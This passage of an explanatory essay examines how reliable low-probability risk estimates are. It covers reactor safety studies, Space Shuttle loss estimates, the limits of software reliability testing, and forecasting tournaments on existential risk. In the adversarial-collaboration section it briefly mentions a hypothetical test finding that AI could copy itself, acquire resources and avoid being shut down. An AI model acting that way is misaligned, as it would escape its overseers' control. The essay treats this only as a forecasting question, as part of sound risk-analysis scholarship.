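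Such a limit holds only if the natural experiments resemble the new activity in every way that matters. The simplest version of the argument was inadequate because black holes made by cosmic rays would move at different speeds from those made in colliders. A more powerful collider would also need a new analysis. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, studied a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's collision energy and found that the relevant astrophysics changes considerably at higher energies. They ruled out stable black holes that keep their electric charge.

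Ord and colleagues' formula still applies to arguments that limit the outcome, because those can be wrong too. But these arguments don't require a list of pathways, and some are short. Johnson argues that simple safety arguments are less open to bias, because a long chain of reasoning gives experts more chances to choose convenient assumptions.

No similar argument gives a very low upper limit on the probability of global catastrophe as a whole. The limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues drew from humanity's long survival covers only extinction from natural causes. Nothing like nuclear war or an engineered disease has happened billions of times in nature, and no known physical law prevents either from killing a tenth of humanity. A very low estimate for these dangers has to come from analyzing the pathways to catastrophe, and even engineers' careful risk analyses have sometimes left out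 important pathways.

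## How complete engineers' lists of failures have proved

Engineers have calculated small failure probabilities for reactors, rockets and aircraft, and some of these machines have since run long enough for others to compare the calculations with how often they failed. The comparisons give a rough idea of how much a careful list of ways to fail leaves out.

### How trees of failures produce a number

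An event tree starts with one fault and traces everything that could happen next. A fault tree starts with a failure and works back to the smaller faults that could cause it. Its branches meet at an "and", where all the faults have to occur, or at an "or", where any one is enough.

Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside electricity once in ten years and then relies on two diesel generators to keep the reactor cool. Each generator has a 1 in 50 chance of not starting, so both fail 1 time in 2,500. Contaminated fuel in their shared tank would also stop them both, and has a chance of 1 in 2,000. The first calculation is an "and", and joining it to the second with an "or" gives a 9 in 10,000 chance that the plant has no backup power. If operators then fail to restore outside power in time on one occasion in five, the reactor's fuel melts with a yearly probability of

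0.1 × 0.0009 × 0.2 = 0.000018, or about 1 in 56,000.

Suppose that a flood cuts the outside power and disables both generators once in 5,000 years, and that operators respond too late half the time.

| Causes in the analysis | Yearly chance that the fuel melts |
|---|---|
| Separate generator faults | 1 in 125,000 |
| Generator faults and contaminated fuel | 1 in 56,000 |
| Generator faults, contaminated fuel and flood | 1 in 8,500 |

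Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) point out in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that a real reactor may have billions of possible sequences. Analysts therefore have to select the ones that matter.

The NRC distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that come from a lack of knowledge. In this example, parameter uncertainty is doubt about whether a generator fails 1 time in 50 or 1 in 30, and model uncertainty is doubt about whether the two generators fail independently. Completeness uncertainty is doubt about whether something like the flood is missing from the list of failures.

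### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Atomic Energy Commission started the first full analysis of this kind in the early 1970s. One of its officials, Stephen Hanauer, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the result in 1975. It put the chance of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of 5.

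Lewis and colleagues reviewed the study for the NRC three years later. They considered the method sound and could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the stated uncertainty was too small. For example, the analysts had examined only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without widening the range.

The worst case Lewis and colleagues found was the treatment of control rods, which shut a reactor down. The analysts needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If rods failed independently, all three would fail 1 time in a trillion. If one in every hundred rod failures involved all three, the chance would be 1 in a million. The analysts took the geometric mean of these two figures, 1 in a billion. Lewis and colleagues found no good reason for using the geometric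 mean instead of an ordinary average, which would have given about 1 in 2 million, 500 times as high. They recommended giving only upper and lower bounds when the data are this poor.

During a test at an American-designed reactor in Germany, operators found the whole shutdown system out of order. From that one failure in 659 reactor-years (years of operation added up over all reactors), NRC staff put the chance of a shutdown system failing in an emergency at about 6 in 100,000, four to five times the study's estimate.

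Other features of the study made its probabilities too high. A list of failures can omit ways of stopping an accident as well as causes of one. The analysts did not account for operators' ability to improvise, although improvisation had helped during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

The reviewers disagreed about how much risk the missing sequences could add. They all accepted that no tree can be complete in a mathematical sense, and that analysts should try to show that the missing sequences add little. Nobody had found a new sequence since the study's publication that would double or triple the total risk. Some reviewers concluded that unlisted sequences could add at most a small multiple of the study's figure, not a factor of ten. The physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could be so confident about a system as complex as a nuclear plant.

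*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply from the nuclear industry's side, drew on earlier reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute. It argued that the study's figures were probably too high and, at worst, too low by a factor of less than 4.

In January 1979 the NRC said it no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable, in a statement quoted by WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power. Ten weeks later, part of the reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania.

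### Counting core melts

In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett compare the study's prediction with worldwide experience up to the end of 2012. They count three accidents in 15,080 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, which is four times the predicted rate and just inside the study's range.

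The ratio depends heavily on what counts as an accident and when the count starts and stops. The table shows the ratio for the same record under several counting rules.

| What to count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Yearly rate | Multiple of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each accident once | 3 | 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Every reactor whose core melted | 5 | 15,080 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 |
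| Accidents up to Chernobyl | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
| Accidents after Chernobyl | 1 | 11,080 | 1 in 11,000 | 1.8 |
| Only accidents from causes in the study | 1 | 15,080 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |

Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima once because a single earthquake and tsunami started it, although three reactors there melted down. This is reasonable for estimating how often such disasters happen, but all three meltdowns count when estimating how likely a particular reactor is to melt down.

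The prediction was also for American reactors, and the study never examined the Soviet design used at Chernobyl. On the other hand, the count leaves out earlier accidents that melted a small part of the fuel, such as those at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969.

Even the simplest count is weak evidence for a factor of exactly four. If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, 15,080 reactor-years would have produced 0.75 accidents on average, with a 4% chance of three or more. The record is compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 24,000 and 1 in 1,700. People also tend to make such counts soon after an accident, which makes the rate look higher. Another 5,000 reactor-years without a core melt, or about twelve years with 430 reactors, would lower the ratio from four to three.

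The last row of the table is the most relevant to completeness. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a known risk. They argue that poor diagnostic equipment in the control room caused the accident at Three Mile Island, and that the study's estimate of the chance of losing emergency cooling did not account for it. At Chernobyl, operators took dangerous actions of a kind that no risk analysis then covered. On this reading, the study was accurate about the pathways it listed, and nearly all of the gap came from the ones it missed.

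But whether Three Mile Island was on the list depends on how broadly we read its entries. The accident began when a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The study had named small leaks and human errors as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was not acting on this. The general pathway was on the list, though the reason for the operators' mistake was not. If we count the accident as listed, the listed causes produced about one core melt per 7,500 reactor-years, nearly three times the predicted rate, so missing pathways explain less of the gap between the predicted and actual rates.

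### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. He reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

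NASA officials argued that past rocket failures were not a fair guide to the Shuttle's risk because the Shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman pointed out that this could mean either that the chance was high or only that it ought to be. The managers' figure did not come from a list of ways the Shuttle could fail.

Louis Ullian was the range safety officer, responsible for protecting the public from failed launches. He counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle used two such rockets, which roughly doubled the chance of a rocket failure on each launch.

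Feynman also made an allowance for faults nobody had found yet. The Shuttle's main engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, 13 in the first half of that time and three in the second. Feynman thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, so this gave a probability of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Like the Good–Turing estimate, this method requires a record of past surprises, but it can be used without knowing what the next one will be.

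Before a rubber O-ring failed completely on *Challenger*, NASA had known that these booster rocket seals could fail. Hot gas had eroded some of them on earlier flights, and officials reasoned that they had a "safety factor of three" because the gas had burned through only a third of the depth that would cause failure. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so the erosion showed that something was wrong and could not be evidence of safety.

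In 2003 *Columbia* broke up during re-entry after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing. By the time the Shuttle program ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The table shows how many losses each estimate implied over 135 flights. Most of the figures come from Benjamin and colleagues, and the 1986 figure comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

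| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Losses implied in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Managers before *Challenger* | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| J. H. Wiggins Co., engineering judgement, 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.14 to 0.01 |
| SERA Inc., using more failure data, 1983 | 1 in 35 | 3.9 |
| Working engineers, in Feynman's account | 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| Contractor's study just after *Challenger* | 1 in 78 | 1.7 |
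| NASA's partial risk analysis, 1995 | 1 in 131 | 1.0 |
| NASA's unpublished analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 | 0.6 |
| NASA's full risk analyses, 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | 2.2 to 1.5 |

The analyses based on failure data were fairly accurate, and SERA's came just over two years before the first disaster. The later analysts already knew about *Challenger*, and the last group also knew about *Columbia*. The managers' figure was far too low. If it had been correct, the chance of losing two or more Shuttles would have been about 1 in a million.

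NASA later reconstructed the risk of each flight using everything it had learned. collectSPACE quotes a press report that puts the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. At those odds, NASA would have lost two or three Shuttles on average in the first 25 flights. It lost one, and the chance of losing no more than one was 25%, so the reconstruction is plausible. But analysts who know which parts failed may overestimate how dangerous those parts had been.

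Hamlin (2011) reports in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the Shuttle's risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and that it fell in steps after the accidents. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, more debris struck the Shuttle, and Benjamin and colleagues estimated that this raised the total risk by about 80%.

Benjamin and colleagues describe the causes of the Challenger and Columbia losses as underappreciated rather than unknown. Engineers knew before the accidents that cold O-rings could fail and that foam could hit the Shuttle, but earlier successes had made NASA too confident. To correct their estimate, managers needed better probabilities for the pathways they already had, rather than a longer list.

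### NASA's allowance for unknown risks

Benjamin and colleagues propose adding a margin to a new system's calculated risk to cover unknown or underappreciated causes of failure. They estimate the margin from past programmes by dividing a system's total risk when it first flew by the risk that analysts could have calculated at the time.

For the Shuttle, analysts started with the reconstructed risk and removed what NASA had learned from the two accidents. Just before the *Challenger* flight, the total risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found. By the 87th flight, it was about three times as high. Nobody had done such an analysis for the older rockets, so the analysts compared early failure rates with later ones. The early rate was about ten times the later rate for the Soviet Soyuz family and about three times for the American Atlas. The two rates were about equal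 for the Delta, which reused a design whose faults engineers had already found.

The table gives their suggested margins as multiples of the known risk. A margin of four means the total risk is five times the known risk.

| Conditions | Margin | Model case |
|---|---|---|
| Little time pressure, safety before cost, familiar technology | about 1 | Delta |
| Moderate time pressure, cost as important as safety | about 2 | Atlas |
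| Strong time pressure, new technology, cost as important as safety | about 4 | Shuttle |
| Extreme time pressure, technology well beyond past experience, cost before safety | up to 9 | Soyuz |
| At least 125 flights, with evidence that the risk has levelled off | 0 | All four after 125 flights |

If NASA accepts a 1 in 300 chance of losing a crew on a new vehicle's first flight and adds a margin of four times the calculated risk, the calculated risk must be no higher than 1 in 1,500.

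The margin shrinks because engineers find and remove the cause of each failure, not merely because time passes or analysts become more confident. In all four programmes, the total risk fell by half about every 40 flights while most of it came from unknown and underappreciated causes. At that rate, about a tenth of the original risk remains after 125 flights.

These multipliers are rough, and Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of estimating the early failure rates give very different answers. Their margin of about one for Delta is more cautious than their data, which suggest that its unknown risks were close to zero at first launch. The multipliers apply only to full analyses whose results agree with experience of similar systems. The actual rate of Shuttle losses was about 1,500 times the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000.

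Unknown risk also may not be a fixed multiple of known risk. Benjamin and colleagues argue that safety measures often protect against more than their original target. After the loss of *Columbia*, for example, astronauts inspected the Shuttle in orbit for foam damage, which also helped them find damage from micrometeoroids. But they accept that a narrow repair would not have this effect. Suppose a rocket has a known risk of 1 in 100 and an unknown risk of 4 in 100. If engineers repair only the known faults and cut the known risk to 1 in 10,000, the unknown risk is still 4 in 100, which is now 400 times the known risk instead of 4 times.

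Whether unlisted causes multiply the calculated risk or add a fixed amount to it matters most when the estimate is very low. Even the largest margin, a factor of ten, raises a calculated risk of 1 in a billion only to 1 in 100 million. But if unlisted causes add a fixed amount that the analysis cannot detect, that amount could exceed the calculated risk by any factor, as the chance of a flawed argument can.

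### Why testing cannot establish one in a billion

For some systems, such as the computers that control an airliner, engineers aim for a failure probability as low as 1 in a billion. In principle, they could test for this without listing causes, by running the system until they had enough evidence. But Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 10 billion hours before it failed.

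| Copies under test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure would still leave the rate very uncertain, so a proper test would take even longer.

The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year with a Bayesian argument that works like Laplace's rule. If all failure rates seemed equally likely beforehand, a thousand hours without failure justify only a 50% probability that the next thousand will also be free of failures. Anyone who claims a billion failure-free hours after such a test must have been nearly convinced of that before the test began. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically as "relatively modest".

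Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as programmers remove its errors. In an earlier experiment, removing six errors reduced one program's chance of failure per input from nearly certain to less than 1 in 1,000. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but finding the last error alone would take about 340,000 years.

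The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the computer follow the majority. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, two of them fail together about once in 100 million hours. If they always fail together, the system could fail as often as once in about 280 hours. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For very reliable programs, nobody could run such an experiment long enough to see whether the versions fail independently.

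One exception is a program that acts only rarely in service, because engineers can test it much faster than it will run. Butler and Finelli calculate that the average wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years if the program handles one input a day in service and each input takes a tenth of a second to test. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all.

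### What aviation's record adds

Butler and Finelli predicted that, unless engineers made major changes to how they designed and checked life-critical software, major disasters were "almost certain to occur with increasing frequency". Airliners have since come to depend far more on software, yet the rate of fatal airline accidents has fallen. Their argument showed that nobody could prove very low failure rates in advance, but it did not rule out achieving them.

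In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer agrees that tests and calculations cannot establish the reliability of a new airliner. He attributes the industry's safety record to three habits. Manufacturers change designs slowly, so most of a new aircraft resembles one already in service. Airlines fly each design for millions of hours. Investigators study the crashes, and engineers correct the faults they reveal. The first jet airliner, the British Comet, broke up in flight in 1954 because of metal fatigue, and designers of later jets learned from it.

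Downer's account fits Benjamin and colleagues' finding that the risk in rockets fell after failures revealed its causes. It also explains why the record supports less confidence in an unfamiliar design. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, within two years of the model's entry into service, after a faulty sensor on each plane caused new software to push the nose down repeatedly.

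Even a very large fleet provides limited evidence about one system. If 10,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year, they accumulate 300 million hours in ten years. By the 3/*n* rule, no failures of that system in that time would support a limit of 1 in 100 million per hour, still ten times the usual target. Reactors accumulate experience much more slowly, since only a few hundred operate worldwide, in several designs. No such experience is available for global catastrophes.

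### Remembered failures and forgotten estimates

Failures like *Challenger* may make engineers seem wrong more often than they are. Suppose 1,000 dams each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, and engineers have estimated this correctly. About ten will fail in a decade. Each failure may lead to an inquiry into why the engineers thought the dam was safe, but the estimates for the other 990 dams will get little attention.

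Overestimates of risk attract less attention than underestimates. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* describes an analysis during the Apollo programme in which General Electric put NASA's chance of landing someone on the Moon and returning them safely at less than 5%. NASA then attempted seven landings. Six succeeded, and all seven crews came home. If the chance of success had really been 5% each time, the probability of six or more successes would have been about 1 in 10 million. The analysis may have been reasonable for the equipment before engineers improved it, but it was a poor forecast. It also strengthened NASA's preference for relying on good design instead of numerical risk analysis, a preference that lasted until the *Challenger* disaster.

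A fair comparison has to include every system of a given kind, whether or not it failed. Benjamin and colleagues do this for 19 rocket families that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Of the first five launches of each family for which they had data, 28% failed, compared with 7% of all launches. This is good evidence that new rockets are about four times as likely to fail as their long-run record suggests, but it does not test predictions, because engineers had not calculated the risk of most of these rockets in advance.

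The reactor comparison covers every commercial reactor in the world, but it tests only one prediction, and three accidents are too few to measure its error precisely. Lower estimates are even harder to check, unless they are far too low. An engineer who calculates a risk of 1 in a million a year for a new machine cannot look up how accurate similar estimates have proved, because 15,080 machine-years would probably pass without a failure even if the true risk were 1 in 50,000 a year.

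## What panels of experts and forecasters say about catastrophe, and how far to trust them

Nobody can check a predicted rate of global catastrophes against a record of real ones, as engineers can with reactor and rocket failures, so governments and journalists who want a number usually quote a panel of experts or forecasters. Researchers have closely studied one such panel, the superforecasters and experts who took part in a 2022 tournament.

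### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. It had four stages, according to what Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told 80,000 Hours.

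1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which debated and revised again.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and made final changes.

Everyone estimated the chances of catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered questions that would resolve sooner, and wrote more than five million words explaining their answers.

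The organisers set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule. Because a reward paid in 2100 would motivate nobody, participants gave their own long-range forecasts without payment. They then earned rewards for predicting what the superforecasters and experts would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Teammates also voted on whose explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

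Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,500 members of the public. People paid for correctly predicting superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for correctly predicting events, and both groups did better than people who earned nothing. But the questions were short-range, and superforecasters are usually close to the truth on those. If superforecasters are wrong about extinction, the method rewards people for matching their error. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of every risk, but this is only weak evidence that the risks are low.

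The table gives the main medians, all from the unpaid answers. In rows about a single cause, the last column covers only experts in that field, except in the bottom row.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
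| Extinction from causes outside human control | about 0.004% | 0.004% |

The 1 in 25,000 in the bottom row is the only very low probability on which the two groups agreed. It covers dangers such as asteroids, which have long natural records, and it is well within the limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues inferred from humanity's survival. So the experts were not more worried about everything, and the two groups disagreed where they had no such record.

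Individual forecasts also vary enormously, which a median does not show. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* compares high and low individual forecasts in four categories of extinction risk. Even without the people who answered zero, the 95th percentile was 66,500 to 489,000 times the 5th. Standard ways of averaging the same answers gave results that differed by a factor of 12 to 179, so a panel's overall estimate depends partly on the averaging method.

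### Four months of argument

The debate changed few minds. The AI experts lowered their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters lowered theirs from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank by about half in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger doubts that persuasion caused even this change, because news about AI safety during the tournament may have reassured the experts.

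The format may have been partly to blame. In comments on the announcement, participants recalled being on large teams of mostly anonymous usernames and waiting over a week for replies. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that people look for evidence to confirm their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried other people were. This counts against the highest estimates, but someone who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 by 2100 is just as unlikely to be proved wrong.

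The participants were also not a random sample. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. Their absence probably raised the superforecasters' median. Some of the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the dangers to join, which would have lowered the experts' median. But 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives high priority to existential risk.

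### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The institute also surveyed college graduates outside the tournament. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both fell between the superforecasters' answers and the experts'. When researchers asked people from the same sample again in a different format, the medians were 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million, respectively 750,000 and 600,000 times lower.

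Unlike the first survey, the second asked people to complete "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage, and showed them ten examples of known probabilities, from a coin toss (1 in 2) through death by lightning (1 in 300,000) to a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Both changes were made at once, so the result does not show how much each contributed. When the researchers removed the lowest examples in a follow-up, several respondents chose the lowest number that was left. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list.

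Percentages can also be vague. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer that she was an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction and put the chance at about 15%.

Neither median from the public looks like a settled belief, and the lower one, 1 in 15 million, also looks too low. Extinction from any cause must be at least as likely as extinction from an asteroid or comet, and Ord's estimate for those was about 1 in a million per century. Unless his figure is at least ten times too high, or nearly all of it is the risk of permanent ruin without extinction, the public's lower median is too low. There is no comparable check for the 5% median.

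In September 2024 Karger said the institute had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. The effect on them would probably be smaller, since many of the experts had already settled on a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But even a hundredfold effect, far smaller than the public's, would lower the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction from 1% to 1 in 10,000.

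The wording of a question can change experts' forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a survey that asked some AI researchers for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, such as 50%, of being reached, and asked others for the probability that it would be reached by a given year. The two questions are logically equivalent, but they produced different forecasts for every milestone.

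Researchers can choose between formats by testing them on small probabilities that are already known. Karger demonstrated this by asking the 80,000 Hours interviewer for the chance that an American will die of a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger gave as roughly correct. The low reference figure raised her estimate and improved it. Larger experiments could identify the better format for questions with known answers, but researchers would still have to assume that it is also better for extinction.

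### The first 38 answers

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability that each gave to what happened.

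| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Individual participants failed to beat two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the "no change" rule but not the trend rule.

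The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Their success, like that of forecasters who round small probabilities down to zero, is no reason to believe a very low estimate.

The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the various risks were all close to zero. The institute therefore could not use short-range accuracy, as it had hoped, to tell whose long-range estimates deserved more trust.

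### What the olympiad result proves

The olympiad result is the most striking miss. A likelihood ratio measures its strength as evidence by comparing how probable the result was under two rival hypotheses. The experts gave it a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, so the ratio is 3.7 in the experts' favour. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right about AI progress should now think there is a 79% chance that the experts are right.

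The same miss can be used to test whether superforecasters' low probabilities about AI are too low in general. Suppose the alternative is that events to which they give 2.3% happen 20% of the time. The miss is then about 8.7 times as likely (0.2/0.023) under this alternative as it would be if their probabilities were accurate. For a reader who had given the alternative a 10% chance before the miss, Bayes' rule raises that chance to about 49%.

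Treating the four AI results as separate evidence would be a mistake, because faster progress in language models than most people expected probably explains much of all four. Multiplying their ratios as if they were independent gives 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. If they depended completely on that one cause, together they would count about as much as a single result, with a ratio between 2 and 4. The right figure is between these extremes, probably nearer the lower one.

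Choosing the worst miss after seeing the results also exaggerates its importance. If a forecaster correctly gives a 2.3% chance to one surprising outcome on each of 38 independent questions, there is a 59% chance that at least one of those outcomes will happen.

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and experts 600,000. The superforecasters were closer on both measures. In both fields they expected less change than the experts did, which made their forecasts more accurate when a technology stalled but less accurate when it advanced quickly.

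The writer Benjamin Todd found a similar order in his October 2026 review of 18 months of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This makes it harder to blame the tournament's misses on a few unlucky questions. But the review covers only AI, so it doesn't show how well the same groups forecast in fields where progress disappoints. Neither set of results tests whether rapid progress would lead to a catastrophe.

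### Two groups chosen to disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the project, in which eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" experts took part over eight weeks in spring 2023. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

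The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Since the organisers picked people for their opposing views, the gap does not measure how much experts in general disagree. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of their disagreement.

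The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics put the chance of such a finding at about 1% and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The participants expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

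The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed much less about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

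The sceptics' 0.12% therefore largely reflects their view of timing. If their 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, between 2 and 3 percentage points would fall before 2100, about twenty times their estimate. This comparison is rough because the 30% includes outcomes less severe than an existential catastrophe. Still, such a low figure depends on several centuries of slow change after AI overtakes people at most work, and superforecasters have so far predicted the speed of AI progress poorly.

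### Weighting experts by test questions

A panel could give more weight to the members who have earned it, instead of treating everyone equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out the best-known method in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Volcanologists have used his method to judge the danger from the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat.

In Cooke's method, experts give a median and a range for each quantity, with a 5% chance that the true value lies below the range and a 5% chance that it lies above. The analyst includes test questions from the same field whose answers are known to the analyst but not to the experts. With 20 test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should expect one true value below the range, nine between the bottom of the range and the median, nine between the median and the top, and one above the range.

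To measure the mismatch, the analyst calculates

*I* = Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

where *s* is the share of true answers in each of the four regions and *p* is the share expected there (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%). The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which the analyst finds by comparing 2*NI* with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here *N* is the number of questions.

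| Expert | Answers below, in the lower part, in the upper part, above | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 |
| B | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 |

The analyst multiplies this calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, and may exclude experts whose calibration falls below a threshold. Expert C's ranges missed half the answers, so C would have almost no influence, however narrow those ranges were.

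*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* credits conservation biologists with important improvements to structured methods of questioning experts, and recommends that people who study existential risk use a wider range of techniques. Cooke's method is a good way to give less weight to confident people with poor records. It works best when the test questions resemble the real question, as measurements from one volcano resemble those from another. However, 20 test questions about 5% and 95% limits cannot test a claim of 1 in 10,000.

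The tournament's results suggest that weighting forecasters by accuracy would not settle the dispute about catastrophe either. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of risk, so giving the accurate ones more weight should barely change the combined estimate.

### Estimates in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the survey's results for May and June 2026. Experts answered some questions assuming either slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, or rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

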